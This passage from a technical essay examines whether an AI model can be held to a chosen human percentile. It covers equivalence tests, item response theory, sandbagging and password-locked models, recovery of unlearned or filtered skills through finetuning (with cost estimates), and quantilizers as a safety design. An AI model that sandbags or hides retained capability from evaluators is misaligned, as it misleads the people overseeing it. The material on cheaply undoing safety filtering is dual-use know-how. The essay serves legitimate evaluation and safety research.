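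(s − L)/SE > 1.645 and (U − s)/SE > 1.645.

The first condition rules out a model that is too weak and the second rules out one that is too strong. Together, they require the whole 90% interval to lie inside the band.

Suppose the developer and an outside evaluator agreed on a band from the 45th to the 55th percentile, which corresponds to scores of 58.5% to 61.5%. The model that scored 61% is 2.5 points above the bottom of the band and 0.5 points below the top. Dividing by the standard error of 1.54 points gives 1.62 and 0.32, so the model fails both tests. The result is undetermined, because the model may well be in the band but 1,000 questions are too few to show that it is.

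Even 4,100 questions would rarely be enough. A model with a true score of exactly 60% would pass only about a quarter of the time, because its measured score would have to land within 0.25 points of the target. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × s(1 − s) / m²

where m is half the width of the band. This comes to about 9,100. A model that is really at the 52nd percentile would need about twice as many, because it is closer to the edge. Singh's version of the formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28. This understates the requirement, since a model with no true difference would pass both tests only 60% of the time, not the 80% that Singh states.

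These figures also assume that the human average is known exactly. With a norm sample of 100 people, that average has a standard error of 1.2 points. Since 1.645 × 1.2 is about 2 points, more than the 1.5 points allowed, the model couldn't pass no matter how many questions it answered. The table shows what an exactly average model would need for an 80% chance of passing, if the questions and the people each contribute half the variance.

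| Agreed band | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| 45th to 55th percentile | 18,000 | 1,100 |
| 40th to 60th | 4,400 | 270 |
| 35th to 65th | 1,900 | 120 |

For most purposes, one of the wider bands is probably good enough, because a simulated student at the 42nd percentile is still fairly ordinary. A team that wants only a ceiling can drop the first condition and test whether the model is below the upper limit.

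The developer has to choose the band before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that fits. The 90% interval for the 61% score runs from 58.5% to 63.5%, so the developer could claim afterwards that the model is equivalent to the average person "within 3.6 points". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins exclusion bounds. They correctly describe which differences the data rule out, but they don't show that the remaining differences are small enough to ignore.

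### Fewer questions with item response theory

A question that nearly everyone gets right reveals little about whether a test-taker is at the 45th or the 55th percentile. In IRT, a question with discrimination a gives

I = a² P(1 − P)

units of information about a test-taker whose chance of answering it correctly is P. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that a question is most informative when P is one half, so that the outcome is hardest to predict.

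At the median, five percentile points equal 0.126 standard deviations of ability. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five points therefore requires a standard error of 0.064, which corresponds to test information of about 243 (one divided by the standard error squared). A question with difficulty close to the test-taker's ability contributes about a²/4 to that total, where a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The test needs about 970 such questions if a = 1, or about 240 if a = 2.

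The invented test needed 4,100 questions because its questions separate people poorly. Its scores rise by 12 points per standard deviation of ability, whereas scores on matched questions with a discrimination of 1 would rise at a rate of 25 points per standard deviation near the median. The invented questions are about as informative as questions with a discrimination of 0.5. Matched questions with a discrimination of 1 would therefore cut the numbers of questions in the last table by about three-quarters, but the developer would still need just as many people.

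Computerized adaptive testing automatically matches questions to the test-taker's ability. The program estimates that ability after each answer, chooses the unused question that is most informative at that estimate, and stops when the standard error is small enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) follows a simulated model through training and shows that the best questions can differ greatly between weak and strong models. A developer with a target percentile knows roughly what ability to expect, so a fixed set of questions matched to that ability would work nearly as well as adaptive testing.

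*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on a secret bank of 2,815 Chinese medical questions. More than 40,000 senior medical students had answered questions from the bank, and their answers were used to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. Each model answered the whole bank and also took an adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate reached 0.3, after 37 questions on average.

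If the students' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, we can convert the models' abilities to percentiles, though Zheng and colleagues don't do this. GPT-4 had an ability of 1.29 on the whole bank and 1.31 after 38 adaptive questions, both at the 90th percentile of these students. Qwen2.5-7B had an ability of 0.10 on the whole bank, at the 54th percentile, and −0.10 on the adaptive test, at the 46th.

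A standard error of 0.3 is far too large for a percentile claim, because the 95% interval for a model estimated at the median runs from the 28th percentile to the 72nd. Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to rank the models, and the adaptive test put them in the same order as the full question bank. That is surprisingly good, since many neighbouring models differed by less than 0.05. The average discrimination in the bank was 1.01 and the highest was 1.52, so testing a model at the median would more realistically take 970 questions than 240.

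An adaptive test also has to report the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct. A strong model gets harder questions than a weak one, so both may answer about half of their questions correctly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the raw pass rate on the selected questions may differ from the rate on the full test.

### When people and models find different questions hard

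Converting a model's answers to a human percentile with IRT works only if the questions measure one main ability and the questions that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Zheng and colleagues checked the first condition on the students' answers and found one dominant factor. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked it on 71 models' answers to 1,100 medical questions. Removing the questions that didn't fit with others on the same topic left 645.

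The second condition often fails. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares the calculated probability that an average American student would answer each question correctly with the probability that each of 18 models gave to the right answer. The correlations were mostly weak. On some fourth-grade history questions they were negative, so the models were more confident on questions that children found harder. The calculated probabilities matched the actual share of students who answered correctly almost perfectly, so errors in the calculation don't explain the weak correlations.

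The failure can greatly change the measured percentile. The limited model from the first section got half of the easy questions (b = −1) and half of the hard ones (b = 1) right. IRT would estimate its ability at −1 (the 16th percentile) from the easy questions alone, and at 1 (the 84th percentile) from the hard ones alone.

Person-fit statistics detect such test-takers. One of them, infit, compares the actual answers with the ones IRT predicts:

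infit = Σ(x − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is 1. Measured against the average person's chances from the first section (82% on easy questions and 18% on hard ones), the limited model has an infit of 2.35. With 100 questions, chance would typically move the value by about 0.16, so this model clearly isn't answering like an average person.

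An infit far below 1 is also suspicious. A model that gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong has the average person's total score, but its infit is 0.22 because its answers are too predictable, like the moves of the chess network that always plays the likeliest move. On short tests, real people often have low values too. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), 37% of people and 53% of simulated respondents were below 0.70 on a seven-item scale of mobile-device skills.

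A related statistic, outfit, is more sensitive to single surprises, such as a lucky guess on a very hard question (*TopicResponse*, 2016). Another, l_z, measures how unlikely the whole pattern of answers is for someone of the estimated ability. Exam bodies can use such statistics to look for cheating (*Simplicity Above Elegance*, 2026). Such statistics would probably flag Gan and colleagues' limited model because it missed easy questions as often as medium ones.

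Adaptive testing can hide a pattern of answers that is unlike a person's. If every question is chosen so that the predicted chance of a correct answer, P, is one half, then (x − P)² is 0.25 whether the answer is right (x = 1) or wrong (x = 0), and infit is always exactly 1. An evaluator has to add some questions that should be very easy or very hard for someone at the target percentile. The evaluator must also use difficulties estimated from people's answers. Luo and colleagues identified some models whose success hardly depended on difficulty, but they had estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the result doesn't show whether the other models resemble people.

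### Ratings from head-to-head play

In a field where people already have ratings, such as chess, playing the model against them is an efficient test. Under the Elo formula, ignoring draws, a rating from n games against equally rated opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. On a bell curve fitted to the 2020 Lichess figures, five percentile points at the median equal about 43 rating points, so a 95% interval of plus or minus five percentile points takes about 250 games. This makes a game about as informative as a test question with a discrimination of 2 whose difficulty matches the model's ability.

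A single rating can hide that a model does well against one style of play and badly against another. Wang makes a similar point about language-model leaderboards that turn many head-to-head comparisons into one rating with one error bar. Those leaderboards also compare models only with each other, so their ratings can't be converted to human percentiles unless people of known standing compete too.

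### Contamination, time and tools

A model may have seen the test questions in training, which is called contamination. If a model that would otherwise score 60% has memorized the answers to 10% of the questions, it scores 64% and appears to be at the 63rd percentile. Memorizing fewer than 4% of the questions can push its score out of the band from the 45th to the 55th percentile.

Zheng and colleagues used a secret bank to avoid this. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

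Time limits are harder to match, because a minute of a person's time isn't comparable to a minute of a computer's. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one model averaged less than half a second per question and another nearly two minutes. A developer can instead fix the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning and claim the percentile only for that limit. The developer should also specify which tools the model may use and limit the claim to those tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, but they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

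The scoring rule can matter more than any of these. Singh kept one model's answers to a set of maths problems and changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the text, which raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6%. On the invented test, that would move the model from below the 1st percentile to the 39th.

### Retesting on new questions

A developer who tries twenty adapter strengths and keeps the one that scores closest to 60% has partly selected for luck, so the chosen setting needs a test on new questions. Target calibration error isn't enough to support a percentile claim, because it averages over several requests and the claim needs an interval for one setting.

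The developer needs to measure the new questions' difficulty by testing people. Asking language models to estimate it is cheaper, but *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's school-leaving exam. If the developer underestimates how hard the questions are for people, it will set the target score too high, and the model will end up above its intended percentile.

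Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model passes by chance. A model exactly on the edge of the band has at most a 5% chance of passing one equivalence test. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best, that chance can be as high as 40%, so the developer should report every attempt. The developer should also test again after any change to the weights, the prompt or the tools.

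### What a percentile claim should state

A report that a model is at a chosen percentile should give:

- the reference population, the number of people tested, how the developer recruited and weighted them, and the spread of their scores;
- the exact model version, adapter strength, prompt and temperature, and the number of runs per question;
- the number of questions, how many share a passage or topic, and whether the model could have seen any of them in training or tuning;
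- the time, reasoning and tool limits for people and for the model;
- the scoring rule, including how it treats unfinished answers;
- the target percentile and the band around it, with proof that both were fixed before the test;
- the measured percentile, a 90% interval that includes the error from the norm sample, and the result of the equivalence test;
- accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions as rated by people, with a person-fit statistic;
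- the number of settings and tests the developer tried, and the result on every question.

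## Whether the stronger ability is still there

A limited model can pass an equivalence test at the 50th percentile either because it does not know enough to do better or because it knows more than it uses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same score. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to examine the model's internal workings or train it further.

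### Reading concepts out of a chess model

Jiao and colleagues did both with the chess model Maia-2. They collected 1.15 million positions from Lichess games. In each position, Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and keeps that move at every setting above it. They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The position and the weights stay the same throughout, so only the rating setting can explain the change.

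The model may fail to notice threats at low settings. To test this, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can calculate from the board, such as whether the opponent attacks one of the player's pieces more times than the player defends it. In 93.6% of the positions, the best move dealt with at least one of these concepts that the blunder did not.

They then trained a probe for each concept. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the numbers inside a network. Maia-2 represents a position internally as a list z of 1,024 numbers, and the probe calculates

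P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + c)))

where w is a list of 1,024 weights and c is a constant, both learned from positions with known answers. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and for a typical concept this varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the model represents these concepts in much the same way whether it is playing well or badly.

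Probes are imperfect evidence of knowledge. The network always receives the whole board, and every concept can be computed from it, so a probe might find information that the network never learned to use. Detecting a threat also doesn't guarantee finding the right reply. A beginner may see that their queen is under attack and still choose the wrong way to save it.

### Recovering the better moves

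Retraining the output layer is a better test of whether the model can find the right reply, because that layer can only reweight the 1,024 numbers it receives. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. They also amplified concepts inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features. Only a few of its 16,384 features are active at once, which makes each one more likely to correspond to something a person could name. For each concept, they multiplied the features that best indicated its presence by between 2 and 20 and fed the result back into the model.

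The table shows how often the model then chose the best move. The third column is a control in which randomly chosen features were amplified.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

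The new output layers might have learned the right moves from the low-setting examples they were trained on. To check, Jiao and colleagues trained another set only on the model's internal states at the highest setting. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the low-setting examples explain little of the improvement.

On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest. An evaluator who retrained the model on one kind of position and tested it on another could therefore have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

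The experiment used only positions that Maia-2 solves at a high setting, so the knowledge had to be somewhere in its weights. The results don't show how much of its weak play in ordinary games comes from not using knowledge in its weights. The network is also small, and the concepts describe the current board, not plans several moves deep. The most important limit for our purposes is that Maia-2 learned every level at once and needs the stronger play for its upper settings. A language model finetuned down to one level doesn't need its stronger ability, so the training might overwrite that ability.

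### Finetuning as a measurement

The usual way to check whether a finetuned language model still has its stronger ability is to finetune it again on good answers and measure how far and how fast its score rises. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this on models they had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Finetuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password, and sometimes other locked skills too. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares methods on eleven locked models with up to 32 billion weights, and finds that finetuning is the most reliable of those that change the weights. Evaluators also use finetuning to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and *Eliciting sandbagged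 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

A rising score doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. One safeguard is to test the model on facts that the demonstrations don't contain. If 20 answers about Roman history raise a model's score on Chinese history, the Chinese facts must have come from the model.

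The amount of training is also informative. Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs from n examples with

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. With errors measured in bits, a model that guesses on four-option questions has an error of 2 bits per question.

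Suppose two models start by guessing, with an error of 2 bits, and both finish with an error of 0.3 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.3 after ten examples, so it absorbs 10 × 1.7 = 17 bits. The second improves steadily, so its average gap is half of 1.7, or 0.85, and it absorbs about 850 bits. The first model probably already had the skill, while the second probably had to learn most of it. A model that Gan and colleagues' adapter has pushed towards one answer letter would presumably be more like the first.

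No fixed number of bits separates the two cases. The result depends on the training method, and the first few examples may teach a model only how to format its answers. The evaluator therefore needs to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill.

### Comparison with a naturally weak model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison under nearly ideal conditions. They trained two small language models of the same size, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They then finetuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one improved much faster than the English-only one. They got the same result with two arithmetic models, one that had originally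 learned to multiply and divide and one that had learned only to add and subtract.

Finetuning a strong model to behave exactly like a weak one doesn't make it as weak as the model it imitates. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a percentile to be a ceiling on capability. A model finetuned to perform like the median adult could match that adult's score, difficulty profile and wrong answers, and still recover its old skill after a little training.

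To compare the models fairly, Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) and compared each model's fastest recovery, because a rate that suits one model may not suit another. The two models should also have the same size and general training, since a larger model might learn any subject faster. Gan and colleagues' weak reference wouldn't qualify, because it comes from an older generation and has fewer than half as many weights as the limited model. Lee and colleagues could train a matched model from scratch because their models had only about 100 million weights. Doing the same for a large commercial model would mean repeating most of the original training.

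### How cheaply skills return after unlearning and filtering

Unlearning usually hides a skill more than it removes it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that methods that change the weights can often restore an unlearned model to nearly its original accuracy, though finetuning on unrelated text didn't. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared unlearning with filtering the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text a model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as an unlearned model, and one trained with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as much.

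In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a method that works during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text a model with about 1 billion weights needed to recover.

| Method | Tokens needed to recover |
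|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression required about 20 times as much text as filtering documents alone, compared with 3 times as much for models with 113 million weights. But the models had read about 20 billion tokens in pretraining, so even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that. A model can match an unfiltered model at predicting text without matching it at every medical task. After further training, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at medical questions.

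O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in favour of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. To keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, they used keywords to select and remove about 8% of the documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times as much as models limited after training could resist.

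Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a finetuning run of that size would cost less than $100 if suitable text is readily available. Undoing the filtering in their largest model, which has 3 billion weights and works with proteins instead of text, cost about $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size. The main obstacle may therefore be finding the data and expertise, and the price of computing is a poor measure of how hard those are to get.

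Filtered models can also use information they didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Some newer unlearning methods have held up better in their developers' own tests. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a model that handles both images and text. Retraining it on 20% of the visual data it was supposed to forget raised its accuracy on questions about that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrains several unlearned models and compares them with a model that never saw the removed data. In the best case, the removed text was still almost as hard to extract from the unlearned model after retraining as from the one that had never seen it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports lower accuracy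 after retraining than with earlier methods. These results show that fast recovery isn't inevitable, but each depends on how hard the developers tried to reverse the unlearning.

### Distilling the limited model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues slowed relearning by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the unlearned model still contains but no longer uses. It relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some tests about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

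Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a set of random numbers, α sets how much of the original they discard and β sets the size of the noise. They then distilled the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy. More damage made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. The results were less impressive for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and lost performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired it with too little data.

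Nobody seems to have tried distillation with a percentile target. A developer could finetune a model to the 50th percentile and distil it into a new network, the student, but the student would copy more than the limited model's final answers. If the limited model chooses the wrong option with a probability of 45% and the right one with 40%, a student trained on those probabilities also learns that the right option is a good candidate. The developer could train the student on the chosen answers alone, but that would require more examples. A student at the 50th percentile would also know roughly half of the subject, so it would probably learn the rest faster than Lee and colleagues' English-only model learned Korean.

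Another approach keeps the skill separate from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added small modules to a network and steered each sensitive subject into its own module during pretraining. A developer can then switch off a module to remove most of that skill, while trusted users get the full model. A model with a module switched off resisted finetuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly confines knowledge to removable weights, and reports more resistance than ordinary unlearning. Both methods switch a subject on or off, so they wouldn't by themselves put a model at the 60th percentile.

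### What a failed attempt leaves open

If finetuning doesn't raise the score, the evaluator may have used the wrong learning rate, poor examples or too little training. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of protective methods often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of finetuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred. Few developers of open models publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, with reported results from tests done before its release.

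Good examples may also be hard to find. Greenblatt and Roger warn that finetuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations. Half of all adults could write better answers than a model limited to the average adult's level, but hardly anyone could do so for a model limited to the 99th percentile of virologists. A failed attempt to recover the second model's stronger ability would therefore be much weaker evidence that the ability is gone.

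Even slow recovery after a competent attempt doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that different sets of weights can give identical outputs, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12. Adding 1 to the first number in each pair changes the products to 18 and 16. Similarly, the same training can change the outputs of two equivalent sets of weights by different amounts.

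They tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models by rewriting the weights without changing the outputs. During finetuning, the original unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on its training questions after 125 updates, and the filtered one after 150. A rewritten version of the unfiltered model took 225 updates, although it had read all the documents missing from the filtered model's training data. A rewritten version of the filtered model nearly matched the original unfiltered model's final accuracy on these questions.

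Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. On questions outside the finetuning data, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the original unfiltered model scored 60%, and three short runs of each are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The experiment does show that an evaluator can't infer how much a model knows from its recovery speed alone.

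### Reporting two scores

A developer who claims that a model is at a human percentile should therefore report its performance both as released and after a stated elicitation effort. Roland and colleagues did something similar, giving results before and after finetuning on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, for every method and model size. They warned that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover more, even from a filtered model.

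On the invented test, people average 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points. A limited model might score 60% as released and 70% after finetuning on 500 good answers, which would move it from the 50th percentile to the 80th. If a matched weak model also starts at 60% and reaches 63% after the same training, teaching would explain about 3 of the 10 points, and the other 7 would suggest that the limited model had kept some of its old ability. For someone worried about misuse, the 80th percentile matters either way, because a user could bring the model to that level with this much effort.

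The report should describe the effort to recover the ability in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the number and source of the examples, the training methods and learning rates tried, and the cost. For a dangerous skill, the developer could give these details to an independent evaluator instead of publishing them. How much effort is appropriate depends on who has access to the model. If a company hosts the model and doesn't allow finetuning, careful prompting and repeated attempts may be enough to show what users can get from it. If the company publishes the weights, users can spend as much on recovery as they like, so $100 would be a very low budget for the test.

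## Whether a human-level ceiling would make a model safer

Suppose a developer could limit a model's capability, and not only its performance, to that of an average adult. The main reason to expect such a model to be safer is that people have long experience managing agents about as able as themselves, and no comparable experience with agents far more able than their supervisors. Companies divide duties so that no employee can empty the accounts alone, courts punish fraud, and a manager can usually follow a subordinate's plan well enough to spot its flaws. An agent of ordinary ability should also make familiar kinds of mistakes, most of them small enough for someone to notice and stop.

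### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes building an AGI that is at most as capable as an average person. "Artificial stupidity" is the paper's term for deliberately limiting a system to match human ability at a task. Chatbot makers had already done this to make their chatbots seem human. The makers of Eugene Goostman, for example, presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian with poor English so that judges would forgive its errors.

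Trazzi and Yampolskiy would first restrict the hardware to make the system safer. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, partly because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 12. They would also slow the system down, for example by making it spend longer on complicated decisions, as people do.

Storage is a poor measure of ability. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model that Gan and colleagues started from takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it answered 90% of their reasoning questions correctly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that hardware limits aren't enough, because an AGI might use its hardware more efficiently than a brain does.

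The proposal therefore also includes limits in software, including human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, would supposedly stop an AGI from planning a successful takeover, and conservatism would supposedly make it keep its original values. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because people with the planning fallacy have carried out coups, and conservatism helps only if the original values were good.

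### Bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a later post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes a separate limit for each ability instead of using the average person as the standard. He describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are capable enough to be very useful but lack the combination of abilities needed for a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand the literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuasion or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere.

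Mateusz also wants people to be able to interrupt the system, and argues that limited ability makes this easier. A system can probably be somewhat too capable to be safe unsupervised but still weak enough for people to stop reliably, which leaves a margin for error. The argument assumes people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable. This is plausible for a laboratory robot that waits for approval before each experiment, but less plausible for a program that can send a thousand emails before anyone reads the first.

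### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a mathematical design related to the ceiling. It describes an agent that chooses actions, and it limits expected harm instead of test scores. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If the agent always takes the action with the highest expected profit, it will crash the market whenever that pays best.

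A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always taking the best action that is possible under the base distribution.

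Let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a) that the agent's goal leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

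Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws evenly from the top tenth of the base's actions, so its average draw is at the 95th percentile. Its expected harm is at most ten times the base's. If people would crash the market with one trade in a million, the quantilizer would do so with at most one in 100,000. It would reach that rate only if every crash-causing trade were in the top tenth, which could happen if crashes are profitable.

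The developer doesn't have to know what the hidden harms are, only that people rarely cause them. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same worst-case guarantee serves the agent's goal better. An agent keeps the guarantee only if it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the base does. Within that limit, it does best by giving the top-ranked actions the highest probability allowed until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

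*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on the hidden effects being mostly harmful. If human actions also do a lot of good that the goal leaves out, that good can offset serious harm in the average, so a low average net harm no longer limits the serious harm.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks in which the stated goal was slightly wrong. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained only on that reward leaned until it fell over. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better than agents trained only on the reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Imitating humans was evidently enough to avoid much of the problem.

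### A percentile of actions

The 95th percentile here is a percentile of actions, not of people. In the chess position where 40% of players rated 1100 find the best move, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks moves correctly draws only from the best tenth of the players' choices, all of which are the best move. It therefore plays the best move in every position where at least 10% of the players would find it. No player at the 95th percentile of that group comes close to this, so a quantilizer built on weak players could be very strong.

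The two kinds of percentile are the same if an "action" is a whole performance. Suppose the base distribution consists of complete exam scripts, one from each person in a norm sample. The best tenth of the scripts then comes from the top tenth of people, and a random draw from those scripts is, on average, at the 95th percentile of people. Carey similarly treats a complete way of playing a game as a single action.

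This choice also determines whether the cost bound holds over a long task. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, and people make each one 1% of the time, so they make all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 at every step may make each choice 10% of the time, and so all three once in a thousand attempts. Over n steps, it can make a disaster up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. To keep that factor at 10 over 20 steps, the developer would have to set q at 0.89 for each step, and the average draw would then be at only about the 55th percentile.

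Ranking whole plans applies the factor of 1/q only once, so it doesn't multiply. But the quantilizer can choose only among plans that a person might have carried out from start to finish. If each harm comes from a single action and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the factor doesn't multiply even when actions are ranked separately, and the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's.

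How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter by someone who co-wrote a related proposal for risk-averse AI. A developer could draw 100 actions from a model that imitates people and choose at random among the best ten. The bound would then be relative to the model's behaviour, which may differ from people's.

### When the base is only an imitation

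Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this gap in a method that developers already use. After training a language model to predict human text, they improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a))

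where π(a) is the probability that the new model takes action a and β(a) is the original's. For a quantilizer this is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 when q = 0.1. With a budget of 10, a model can make certain an outcome that the original would produce once in 22,000 tries.

However, a model that stays close to an imitation of people can still behave very differently from people, even if the imitation is close to them. Suppose people would never take some catastrophic action, but an imitation that has never seen the situation gives it a probability of 1%. A careful imitator has to give such actions some probability because the data can't rule them out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may then take the action 10% of the time. Its limit of ten times the imitation's rate allows this, although a limit of ten times the human rate would rule the action out.

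Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator whose predictions combine every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. After a simple, unprecedented event, an agent can switch to a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward while adding only a small, one-off amount of KL divergence. That amount doesn't depend on how safely the people in the training data behaved or on how long the agent acts. More data helps only extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

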